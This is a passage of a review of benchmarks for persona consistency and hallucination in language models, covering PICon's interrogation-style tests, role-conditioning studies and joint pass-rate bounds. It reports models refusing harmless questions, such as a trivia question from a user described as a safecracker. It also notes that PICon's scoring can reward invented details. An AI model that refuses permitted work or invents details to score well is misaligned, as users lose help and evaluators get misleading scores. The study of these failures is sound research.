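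Adding the history can cause what Sun and colleagues call a *personalisation-induced hallucination*, where a model incorrectly answers a factual question that it answers correctly without the history. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to detect when the history is distorting the model's internal representation of a question. One version of the method then removes the history's effect.

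The average can rise even when accuracy on personal questions falls. With Llama 3.1 8B and one method of supplying the history, the correction raised factual accuracy from 17.6% to 80.8% but lowered accuracy on personal questions from 28.4% to 18.4%. The overall score still rose from 23.0% to 49.6%. PFQABench also never scores the same answer for both personal and factual accuracy, so it can't measure how often a reply gets a personal detail and a public fact right together.

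Role-play tests have introduced similar divisions. *FURINA* (2025) distinguishes between misstating something the model should know from its training data about an established character and contradicting what the prompt says about a newly invented one. The first kind of hallucination is a failure of parametric knowledge and the second a failure of faithfulness, but both concern the character rather than the real world. The paper defines reliability as 100 divided by the hallucination rate, and reports a trade-off between reliability and role-play quality. This scale exaggerates small differences when errors are rare, since a rate of 2% scores 50 and a rate of 4% scores 25.

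*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) splits the use of persona knowledge into four abilities: retaining it accurately, recalling the relevant part, staying within its limits and turning it into a natural reply. This could show whether a model playing Marsh had lost the fact that he was widowed or had retained it but failed to use it. The test draws its characters from 16 English and Chinese novels, so it too measures agreement with a character rather than with real-world facts.

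*Synthia* (2025) tests the persona descriptions themselves. It generates them from people's social media posts, then checks each description for internal contradictions and compares its atomic claims with the original posts. Descriptions that drew on more posts were more faithful to them. This is a rare case in which the same text gets both a self-consistency score and a faithfulness score, but it doesn't test whether a model could keep up the persona in conversation.

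### How PICon questions a simulated person

PICon comes closer to testing persona and real-world fact together. Kim and colleagues designed it for models that stand in for people in surveys, medical training and product research. They took the idea from a declassified 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. The interrogators asked connected questions about a person's life, confronted the person with outside facts and made them recount the same events repeatedly.

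A standard session has these steps:

1. **Opening questions.** The system asks ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and living conditions. They cover birth year, children, education, work, religion and similar facts.
2. **Chained questions.** GPT-5 asks 40 follow-ups, each of which builds on earlier answers. Its instructions are to press for names and details, for example by moving from an employer to a job title, a manager, an office and a route to work.
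3. **Web checks.** During the questioning, GPT-5.1 picks out named people, places and organisations, along with claims about them that a search could verify. The system searches for each one and asks the simulated person to confirm that the search found the right thing.
4. **Repetition.** The system asks the ten opening questions again.

In one example, a simulated professor says that she works full-time at UC Berkeley and taught CS 161. The system finds a Berkeley course with that number, and she confirms that it is the one she meant. When the system asks whether she works full-time or part-time, she says part-time. Her claim about the course passes the web check, but her answers about her position contradict each other.

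PersonaGym asks separate questions, so it can't press a model on its earlier answers as PICon does. If a model playing Marsh said he was widowed, PICon might ask for his wife's name, the church where they married and the year she died, then check whether the answers are consistent.

### Three scores and their formulas

A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the whole session and provides the verdicts for three scores.

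**Internal consistency** combines *cooperativeness*, the share of the 50 turns with a substantive answer, and the *non-contradiction rate*. The latter is 1 minus the share of later answers that contradict anything the simulated person said before, counted from the first substantive answer. The score is their harmonic mean:

Internal consistency = 2 × cooperativeness × non-contradiction ÷ (cooperativeness + non-contradiction)

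**External consistency** combines *coverage*, the share of turns that contain something to search for, and the *non-refutation rate*. For each turn with confirmed claims, the system calculates the share that the search results don't refute, then averages those shares:

External consistency = 2 × coverage × non-refutation ÷ (coverage + non-refutation)

**Retest consistency** is the share of the ten opening questions that get the same answer at the end:

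Retest consistency = matching answers ÷ 10

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts. For the model that Abdulhai and colleagues trained for persona consistency, cooperativeness was 0.20 and non-contradiction was 0.96. The formula gives 2 × 0.20 × 0.96 ÷ 1.16, or about 0.33, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary average. Kim and colleagues report 0.31 because they calculated the score for each of ten personas and then averaged the results.

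The treatment of unverifiable claims is less clear. Kim and colleagues write that they exclude claims for which the search finds too little evidence, but their formula counts every confirmed claim in the denominator. For a turn with two supported claims, one refuted claim and one that the search can't settle, the formula gives a non-refutation rate of 75%, while excluding the unsettled claim gives 67%.

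It is also unclear which external score the PICon software reports. The Python package on the PICon website calls it "external_wilson", and an appendix to the paper describes a statistical lower bound on the share of supported claims. That appendix gives the same human average as the main results, 0.66, so its description may come from an earlier version of the formula. Until this is clear, new scores from the package aren't safe to compare with the published ones.

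### Eight groups of personas against 63 people

Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight groups and gave the same interview to 63 people, who answered as themselves. The project page describes the first version of the study, which had seven groups; the table shows the revised results.

| Group | Internal | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | External | Non-refutation | Coverage | Retest |
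|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| LLM-Persona | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
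| Twin 2K 500 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Character.ai is a commercial service. Consistent LLM (from Abdulhai and colleagues) and OpenCharacter are language models with extra training in playing personas. The other five groups use Gemini 3 Flash with a description of the person or retrieved information about them.

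Kim and colleagues compare the groups overall by plotting each group's three scores as a triangle and measuring its area. People had the largest area, so no group matched them on all three scores. But five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did. People scored higher than those five on internal consistency only because they answered more of the questions.

The judge flagged contradictions in about 6% of real people's later answers. Kim and colleagues checked the judge against five annotators on 200 turns and found chance-corrected agreement of 0.83, compared with 0.89 among the annotators. The annotators saw only simulated people's answers, so the judge's accuracy on real people's answers is unknown.

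The human group also has limits. Participants recruited one another, most were in their twenties to forties, and South Koreans were overrepresented. They were describing their own lives, which is easier than playing a stranger from a written profile, so their results don't show how well an actor would do with the same instructions as the models.

Consistent LLM had the second-lowest internal consistency, although Abdulhai and colleagues had measured its persona consistency at over 0.90 after training. It gave a substantive answer in only about ten of the 50 turns, and many of its other replies were irrelevant. The low score may partly reflect an unfamiliar task, because Abdulhai and colleagues trained the model on flowing conversations and PICon's questions are blunt, such as "State the exact course code."

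Kim and colleagues also argue that earlier checks compare statements in pairs and so miss contradictions that depend on three or more. In one example, a simulated person names a spouse, later says that someone of that name died in 2004, and then gives 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. The last two statements conflict only because the first identifies the spouse. This criticism is only partly fair to Abdulhai and colleagues. The judge in their line-to-line check sees the conversation so far and could detect such a conflict, although it is instructed to list individual lines that clash with the new one.

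The two lowest-scoring groups had extra training, while the three groups with the largest areas all relied on prompts or retrieved information. Kim and colleagues conclude that training a model to play personas doesn't necessarily make it more consistent under questioning. The comparison can't show that prompting is better, because the prompted groups all used Gemini 3 Flash, while Consistent LLM is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A fair test would compare the same base model with and without the training.

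### Different answers to the same questions

Retest consistency should be easy, since the earlier answers are still in the conversation. People scored 0.94, losing some points because replies such as "I already answered that" counted as mismatches. Character.ai scored 0.46, and Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter both scored 0.14. One simulated person's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944.

To see whether the long conversation was the cause, Kim and colleagues started new sessions and asked the opening questions again. Character.ai scored 0.55 for matching answers across sessions, OpenCharacter 0.59 and Consistent LLM 0.31. These scores were higher than before but still poor. The other five groups scored between 0.79 and 0.92.

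Part of this variation could come from models normally choosing words with some randomness, so Kim and colleagues had seven of the groups always choose the most probable next word (Character.ai doesn't allow this setting). They also shuffled the order of the questions. Five groups became slightly more stable, but Consistent LLM fell to 0.15 and OpenCharacter to 0.40. Randomness therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the order of the questions probably matters for these two models.

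A separate test kept the interview on one subject, such as education or work, using one persona from each group. Average internal consistency fell from 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64. Some simulated people stopped giving useful answers, while others kept answering but began to contradict themselves. The Twin 2K 500 persona scored 0.88 when the subject was education but only 0.11 when it was occupation. The test used too few personas to rank the groups, but the results suggest that consistency depends heavily on whether the profile contains the details the interviewer asks about.

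### How Character.ai beat people on facts

Character.ai had the highest external consistency, 0.71 compared with 0.66 for people. Its non-refutation rate was only 0.79, meaning that searches refuted an average of 21% of its confirmed claims in a turn, compared with 5% for people. It still scored higher overall because about two-thirds of its turns contained something to search for, compared with half of people's.

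| | Coverage | Non-refutation | External consistency from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Character.ai | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Character.ai with people's coverage | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

If Character.ai had had the same coverage as people, it would have scored lower than they did. At its actual coverage, about a third of its claims could have been false before its score dropped to the human level. Its lead of 0.05 could be due to chance, since there were only ten Character.ai personas, but the difference in refuted claims is too large to be explained by chance.

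The choice of personas probably contributed to the high score. Character.ai doesn't provide structured profiles, so Kim and colleagues chose characters based on real public figures with Wikipedia pages. They suggest that these figures' large presence on the web explains the score. An actor can mention films, studios and co-stars that are easy to find, whereas an ordinary person may talk about a manager or a local shop that no website mentions. Coverage therefore partly measures how famous the people and things in a persona's life are.

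Kim and colleagues include coverage because a simulated person who never says anything specific is of little use in research. Twin 2K 500 and Consistent LLM, for example, both had a perfect or near-perfect non-refutation rate, but fewer than one in five of their turns contained anything to search for. Consistent LLM also failed to confirm 69% of the claims the system extracted, so its perfect rate is based on very few claims. For readers who care mainly about false statements, the relevant figures are the non-refutation rate, taken separately from coverage, and the number of claims behind it.

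### What PICon leaves out

PICon can test self-consistency and real-world facts in one interview because it defines persona narrowly. It excludes characters from novels and films, because web search results can't be expected to match their fictional worlds. It also ignores tone, preferences and personality. These exclusions make contradictions easier to judge but leave out most of what PersonaGym and CoSER measure.

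PICon's larger omission is the assigned profile, the description that the developer gave the model. Working without it allows PICon to test commercial services that keep their prompts secret, but PICon can then check only whether a simulated person's statements agree with one another. If a developer told a model to play Marsh and it presented itself throughout as a dentist from Leeds, it could get full marks on all three scores. Prompt-to-line consistency would catch the mistake because its judge has the description.

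PICon's factual check is also narrow because it excludes claims about the speaker, even when the persona is a public figure whose biography is online. It would check whether Carrow Point exists, but not whether Edwin Marsh worked there. A simulated celebrity could name the wrong university without penalty, as long as the university was real and the claims about it were true. PICon also supplies no document, so external consistency measures factuality rather than faithfulness.

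Under these rules, a model can score higher by inventing details. Suppose the system asks a simulated office worker for a manager's name, and the profile doesn't include one. The model loses cooperativeness if it says it doesn't know, but if it makes up a common name, it counts as cooperative and may gain coverage. A search is unlikely to prove that no such person exists, so the invented name lowers the model's score only if it later gives a different one.

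The same bias can favour simulated people who know more than a real person would. Real people forget course codes, street names and the dates on certificates, and the human participants failed to give a substantive answer in 14% of turns. A model that always supplied such details could score higher than people while being less like them. TimeChara and CHARM penalise characters for knowing too much, but in PICon the extra knowledge can raise both cooperativeness and coverage.

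## The same task with and without a persona

PICon tests a model while it plays a person, but doesn't show how the same model would have answered without the persona. If an answer contains an invented statistic, we can't tell whether the persona caused it. *Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo and colleagues) includes a no-persona baseline, but its personas are fictional characters. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies the roles that real users give chatbots, such as cardiologist or analyst. Eight models carried out each request both with and without the role.

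### How the pairs were made

Ji and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, for requests in which the user assigned a role and asked for substantial work. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except that only one includes the role. In one pair, the user wants Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, and one version adds "as a data scientist". The researchers discarded requests that depended on the role or still hinted at it after the rewrite.

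Both versions include the same one to three extra constraints, such as a ban on commas, an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Another language model, Qwen3.5-397B, then continues the conversation as the user for three to five turns. The main analysis covers about 1,340 pairs for each model.

Only the first message is fully controlled. The simulated user's later messages depend on the model's replies, so the two conversations can diverge. The simulator's prompt also appears to name the role in both versions. If so, its messages could include hints about the role even in the conversation meant to have none, which would make the two versions more alike and the measured effects smaller.

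### What the scores mean

| Measure | What it checks | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | The answer meets every added constraint | A script, using the rules of an older test named IFEval |
| Non-fabrication | Citations, statistics, named institutions and similar details have support in the conversation | LLM judge |
| Expert depth | The answer weighs priorities, trade-offs and edge cases as an expert would | LLM judge |
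| Procedural fidelity | A plan, table or piece of code is complete and usable | LLM judge |

For the last three measures, a language model uses the request without the role to write three to seven yes/no questions that check whether an answer is good. The judge, again Qwen3.5-397B, applies the same questions to the answers given with and without the role. Each answer is scored from 1 to 5 by the share of questions it passes, where 1 means none and 5 means all.

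Ji and colleagues slightly understate the changes in these scores because they divide each change by 5, although a scale from 1 to 5 spans only 4 points. They report the largest gain in expert depth, 0.99, as 19.8 points, but it means that answers passed about 25 percentage points more of the checklist. Instruction following is scored as a percentage, so its changes need no correction.

### Deeper answers that break more rules

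The table shows the percentage of answers that met every constraint, and the published changes in the other three scores when the request included a role.

| Model | Constraints met, no role | Constraints met, role | Expert depth | Procedure | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9 | 52.4 | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3 | 53.4 | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3 | 53.2 | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.05 |
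| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.84 |

Every model met the constraints less often when given a role, by 17 to 30 points. A script checks the constraints, so a biased judge can't explain the result. The drop was largest for constraints on the body of the answer, such as forbidden words and length limits, and smaller for those on titles and section labels. In one example, the user asks for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) and bans commas. Without a role, the model replied with the pattern alone and passed. As an "analyst", it added an explanation noting that the pattern had no commas, as instructed, but failed because the explanation itself contained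 four.

Answer length explains little of the loss, even though longer answers have more room for a stray comma. Ji and colleagues estimated the role's effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect and values near 0 mean a large loss. Accounting for length changed the ratio only from 0.124 to 0.127.

It is less clear whether expertise caused the loss. There was no third version with an irrelevant addition, such as a name, so any added identity might have had the same effect. The size of the loss probably also depends on the test, since the fictional characters in *Persistent Personas* had little effect on the models' scores on IFBench, a similar test.

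Expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen models and by less in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. It did not change significantly in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3 70B. In the sepsis example, the response with the data scientist role included a warning that the fluids normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The response without a role gave a generic prediction method and scored 1.0 for expert depth, compared with 4.2 with the role.

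Length accounts for a good part of these gains. Among pairs of Qwen answers with similar lengths, the gain in depth was 0.46 instead of 0.97, and the gain in procedure was 0.23 instead of 0.69. Both gains were still significant after a further statistical adjustment for length.

The measured effect of a role also depends on the judge. Ji and colleagues had Qwen3.5-397B and three judges from other companies score 200 pairs of Qwen3.5-397B's answers. All four gave higher marks for procedure when there was a role, by 0.49 to 0.63. The gain in depth ranged from 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Qwen and Gemini rated the answers' expert claims slightly more correct with a role, while GPT-5.4 and Claude rated them slightly less correct. The study therefore provides much better evidence that a role improves thoroughness than that it improves accuracy.

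Ji and colleagues also scored style, but only in the version with a role, so the scores can't show what the role changed. The models scored between 46.7 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 80.3 (Qwen3.5-397B) out of 100 for adopting the role's perspective. Like PersonaGym's scores, these measure how well a model plays a role.

### Do roles cause fabrication?

The main scores give only weak support to Ji and colleagues' conclusion that roles increase unsupported detail. Non-fabrication scores fell significantly in five models, rose significantly in GPT-5.4 and did not change significantly in the other two. The largest fall, in Qwen3.5-4B, was only 0.12 on the five-point scale.

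Another limit of the measure is that the judge checks only whether the conversation supports a detail, not whether the detail is true. Human raters agreed with the judge only moderately on this measure, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.84 to 0.89 for expert depth.

Direct comparisons give a stronger result. For six of the models, a judge comparing both answers on non-fabrication preferred the one with the role only 22% to 36% of the time. But Ji and colleagues don't say how they counted ties, which matters when most answers contain no unsupported details. Direct comparisons can also pick up very small differences. Llama's answers with a role won 66% of the comparisons on expert depth, although their average score was only 0.05 higher.

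Four judges scored the same 200 pairs, and all of them found slightly more unsupported detail in the answers given with a role, with score changes between −0.02 and −0.20. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, at least for Qwen3.5-397B's answers, but its size is uncertain and probably small.

Answer length seems to explain most of whatever effect a role has. Across the Qwen models, non-fabrication fell by 0.06 with a role, but rose by 0.05 among pairs of similar length. Ji and colleagues therefore argue that a role leads to longer, more specific answers, which have more room for unsupported details. The extra errors still matter to a user who receives the longer answer. A length limit might prevent many of them, though Ji and colleagues didn't test this.

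Refusals complicate the comparison further. In one case, a user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. Without a role, the model refused and scored a perfect 5.0 for non-fabrication and 1.0 for depth. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study, invented a journal article and signed it with the name of a doctor at St. Jude's Medical Center. Depth rose to 5.0 and non-fabrication fell to 2.6. The invented reference is a failure, but the model without a role avoided fabrication by not doing the task.

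The change between turns was larger, with non-fabrication falling by 7 to 8 points from the first turn to the second in the four Qwen models. Part of that drop may come from the scoring. The judge assessed each turn together with everything before it, so one unsupported detail could lower several scores.

### Expert personas on a knowledge test

It is easier to see whether a persona affects accuracy on multiple-choice exams, where each question has a single correct answer, than on Ji and colleagues' tasks, which mostly have none. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) used MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions on 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a persona of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a persona of about 150 tokens.

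The loss varied greatly between models. The table compares each model's results with no persona, with the persona chosen for each group of subjects, and averaged over all twelve of the study's personas, most of which were unrelated to the question. The last two models were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Model | No persona | Chosen persona | Average persona |
|---|---|---|---|
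| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recall. That may not explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only become worse at recalling facts should still do about as well as guessing. The persona may instead have disrupted how the model chose between the letters A to D, since the test compares the probabilities of those letters and doesn't use a written answer.

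In two of the four subject groups, including the social sciences, the "expert" was just a description of a helpful assistant. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

The effects on open-ended tasks were mixed. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories and an LLM judge that scores answers out of 10. They report that long expert personas helped with writing, role-play, reasoning, science and extracting information, but hurt coding, mathematics and the humanities. Extraction gained the most, at 0.65 points, and coding lost 0.65. With so few questions per category, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

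The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. With a persona, the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.23 to 7.46 for Llama 3.1 8B and hardly changed for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral 7B's average fell from 8.74 to 7.16, and its scores dropped in all eight categories. In one example, Mistral correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36. With the mathematician persona, it counted nine rolls below 3, when there is only one.

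A safety monitor persona had a clearer benefit, raising the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on 79 attempts to get around a model's safeguards. All of these prompts were harmful, so the test doesn't show whether the persona also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

Hu and colleagues then developed PRISM, a method for using a persona only where it helps. The model answers practice questions with and without a persona, then compares the two answers in both orders. If it prefers the persona's answer both times, that answer becomes training data for a small add-on to the model. A separate gate learns when to turn the add-on on. With PRISM, Qwen2.5 7B kept its 71.7% on MMLU while its MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76. The MMLU score was unlikely to change much because the gate left the add-on off for about 94% of the questions.

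An earlier version of PRISM had the model grade each answer separately. Mistral rated its answers as a mathematician above its answers without a persona in 68 of 100 comparisons, even though the persona cut its MT-Bench mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues think the grader gave higher scores to long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were right. The same bias could inflate the expert depth scores in Ji and colleagues' study, which is another reason to separate thoroughness from accuracy.

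### Other studies of accuracy

Earlier work found smaller effects. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions and found none that was significantly better than no role. Most had no significant effect on a given model, and some made it worse. The two Qwen2.5 models in the main comparison (7 and 72 billion parameters) were insensitive to all 162 roles, but in Hu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 7B lost almost three points even with the chosen persona. The two studies used different prompts and selections of questions, so the loss may depend on the test procedure as much as on the persona.

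Zheng and colleagues also found that choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would raise accuracy substantially. But with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, at least one will often be right by luck. Their methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. They could also hurt performance: Gemma 2 27B did significantly worse on 22% of the tasks when it played a highly specialised expert, and better on only half as many.

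Giving a model an irrelevant name or favourite colour sometimes cut accuracy by almost 30 points, and the effect was significant on 14% to 59% of tasks. These are worst-case figures, because the measure takes the lowest result among twelve names or six colours. An average name would lower accuracy less. Still, the results support the suspicion that some of the losses in Ji and colleagues' study had little to do with expertise.

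Luz de Araujo and colleagues also treat some losses of accuracy as correct behaviour. Their *fidelity* score is the rank correlation between how well the personas do and how well they should do. A model scores lower if it answers as well when playing an uneducated person as when playing a graduate. On average, each step up in education added only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, each step up in specialisation 0.8, and each step closer to the relevant field 0.2.

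As in TimeChara, a model can play a character well by showing no knowledge of things the character wouldn't know. A model playing Edwin Marsh should therefore fail a modern physics exam, but someone who asks for "an expert in physics" wants correct answers.

### When the persona describes the user

A persona can also describe the person asking. "You are a lighthouse keeper" gives the model a role, while "I am a lighthouse keeper" describes the user and should not change the model's answer about when a tower was built. Zheng and colleagues found that prompts with "You are talking to a…" gave slightly better accuracy than those with "You are a…".

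In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a short description of the user, called an *inquiry persona*, before questions that have one correct answer. Some personas fit the question, such as a biology researcher asking about biology, while others came at random from a large collection. The table shows accuracy in percent for six models, all now old, on PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

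| Model | PubMedQA, no description | PubMedQA, fitting | PubMedQA, random | TriviaQA, no description | TriviaQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 | 87.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
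| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

Random descriptions lowered accuracy on PubMedQA in all six models. Claude Sonnet 3 lost 55% of its original accuracy there, even though it was prompted to act as an objective question-answering assistant. On TriviaQA, the other five models' accuracy hardly changed.

Many of the wrong answers were refusals. Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 questions on which a random description of the user had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 cases the response was some form of "I don't know", and in 206 it was a refusal because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One model refused to tell a user described as a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli, on the grounds that it couldn't help with illegal activities. These responses count as errors but make no false claim about the question, so the drop in accuracy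 they cause doesn't indicate more hallucination.

In 35 cases, the model confused the two kinds of persona and adopted the user's identity. When an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, the model replied that, as an orthodontist, it knew about dentistry.

The gains from fitting descriptions may partly come from clues to the answer, because the tested models wrote the descriptions themselves after seeing the question. For a question about where the scientist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, one model described a student writing about chronobiology "in German universities".

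A user's job can also affect how often a model invents variables. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), models wrote 450 construction safety scripts in response to requests from a safety manager, a foreman or a worker. Hallucinated variables appeared in 82% of the foreman's scripts and 87.3% of the worker's. If each job had 150 scripts, the published test statistic implies about 65% for the manager. The difference is statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the test suggests because each prompt went to three models, so the 450 results aren't fully independent.

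### ConsistencyAI and its missing baseline

*Consistency AI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models give different facts to different people. In the study, 19 models listed five facts on each of 15 topics for 100 users, whose descriptions covered age, sex, work and personality. The benchmark measures how similar the answers are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Grok-3 had the highest average, 0.9065, and Mixtral 8x7B the lowest, 0.7896. Similarity also varied by topic, from 0.7865 for the job market to 0.8953 for G7 leaders.

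These scores measure how similar a model's answers are across personas, not whether the answers are true. A model that gave every persona the same five false facts would score close to 1, while one that gave a nurse and an electrician true facts about their own work would score lower. Claude 3.5 Haiku got the highest score on any topic, 0.9554, for a question about powerful militaries, and it opened every answer with the same claim about the United States.

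Missing answers can also distort the comparison. At first, 1,111 of the 28,500 requests got no valid response, and almost four in five of those were about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Banyas and colleagues retried the failed requests and excluded the 108 that still failed. If a model answered some users and not others, that difference would not lower its score.

More seriously, the scores can't be attributed to the users' descriptions. The models ran at their default settings, which include some randomness, so the same user would probably get somewhat different facts on a second attempt. Banyas and colleagues don't report how similar repeated answers to the same user were. If that similarity were also about 0.87, the average across models, the descriptions would have made no measurable difference. Asking each question several times with the same description, and several times with none,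 would show how much of the variation comes from the description.

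## What separate scores cannot show and how tests combine them

Twelve of the main tests differ in what they check an answer against, how they score it, and how they stop a model from scoring well by saying little.

| Test | Answer checked against | Unit of scoring | Scorer | Turns | Protection against evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Supplied document | Whole answer | Two LLM judges | 1 | Answers that ignore the request fail |
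| Vectara's leaderboard | Source article | Whole summary | Detector | 1 | Separate answer rate |
| FaithBench | Source article, with world knowledge for "benign" | Marked passage | People | 1 | None |
| HalluHard | Cited source; for code, existing software | Claim; for code, whole response | LLM judge with web search | 3 | Weak: at most five claims count per answer |
| PersonaGym | Persona description | Whole answer | Two LLM judges | 1 | Weak: refusing the persona costs points on most tasks |
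| Persistent Personas | Character profile and reference answers | Whole answer | LLM judge and script | Up to 102 | Partial: some answers compete with a reference answer |
| FaithEval | Supplied passage | Whole answer | Text matching | 1 | Separate score on passages that contain the answer |
| TimeChara | What the character knows at a given date | Whole answer | LLM judge | 1 | Includes questions the character can answer |
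| FoCus | Notes on the user and an encyclopaedia passage | Selected sentences and wording | Automatic matching | Next answer in a conversation | None |
| ConsisTest | Persona description and earlier lines | Whole answer | Rules and NLI classifier | Next answer in a conversation | "I don't know" scores zero |
| PICon | The speaker's other answers and the web | Whole answer; claims for web checks | LLM judge | 50, plus 10 repeats | Cooperativeness and coverage |
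| Ji and colleagues | The request's constraints and the conversation | Whole answer | Script and LLM judge | 3 to 5 | Separate score for depth |

None of these tests has a model play an assigned character, answer from a document about a real subject, and get a score for both on the same answer. FoCus and PICon come closest, but the persona in FoCus describes the user, and PICon works without the assigned profile. Long conversations about a document are also largely untested, because most tests that supply a text stop after one answer, and the tests that run for 50 turns or more don't supply one.

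HalluHard only partly stops models from raising their scores by making fewer claims. Fan and colleagues argue that judging a fixed number of claims per answer prevents this, but the judge checks at most five, so an answer with only two safe claims still gets a perfect score. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 made between 1,184 and 1,477 of the 1,500 claims that the judge could have checked, depending on their reasoning effort.

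### How many answers pass every check?

Suppose a museum's model plays Edwin Marsh, the lighthouse keeper, and answers 100 questions from the leaflet. Seventy answers are faithful to the leaflet and 80 are in persona. The *joint pass rate*, the share of answers that pass both checks, could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

The range depends on how far the failures overlap. Thirty answers are unfaithful and 20 are out of persona. If no answer has both faults, 50 answers have one of them and the other 50 pass. If all 20 out-of-persona answers are also unfaithful, only 30 answers have a fault and 70 pass. For *k* checks with pass rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the limits are:

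Lowest joint pass rate = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ − (*k* − 1), or zero if that is negative

Highest joint pass rate = the smallest of the separate pass rates

If the museum also checks whether each answer addresses the visitor's question, and 75 do, as many as 30 + 20 + 25 = 75 answers could fail at least one check. The joint pass rate could therefore be as low as 25%, and its maximum is still 70%. If passing one check had no bearing on passing another, 56% of answers would pass the original two checks and 42% would pass all three.

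A few published results include both the separate pass rates and the joint one. For the image questions in the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues report how many answers avoid contradictions, how many cover the essential facts, and how many do both. HalluHard's results for research questions allow a similar comparison, because a claim must cite a real source and that source must support it. All figures are percentages.

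| Model and test | Separate pass rates | Lowest possible | If unrelated | Highest possible | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | No contradiction 58.8; coverage 67.7 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| Grok 4, images | No contradiction 32.0; coverage 57.8 | 0 | 18.5 | 32.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search, citations | Real source 93.0; supported claim 70.5 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 |

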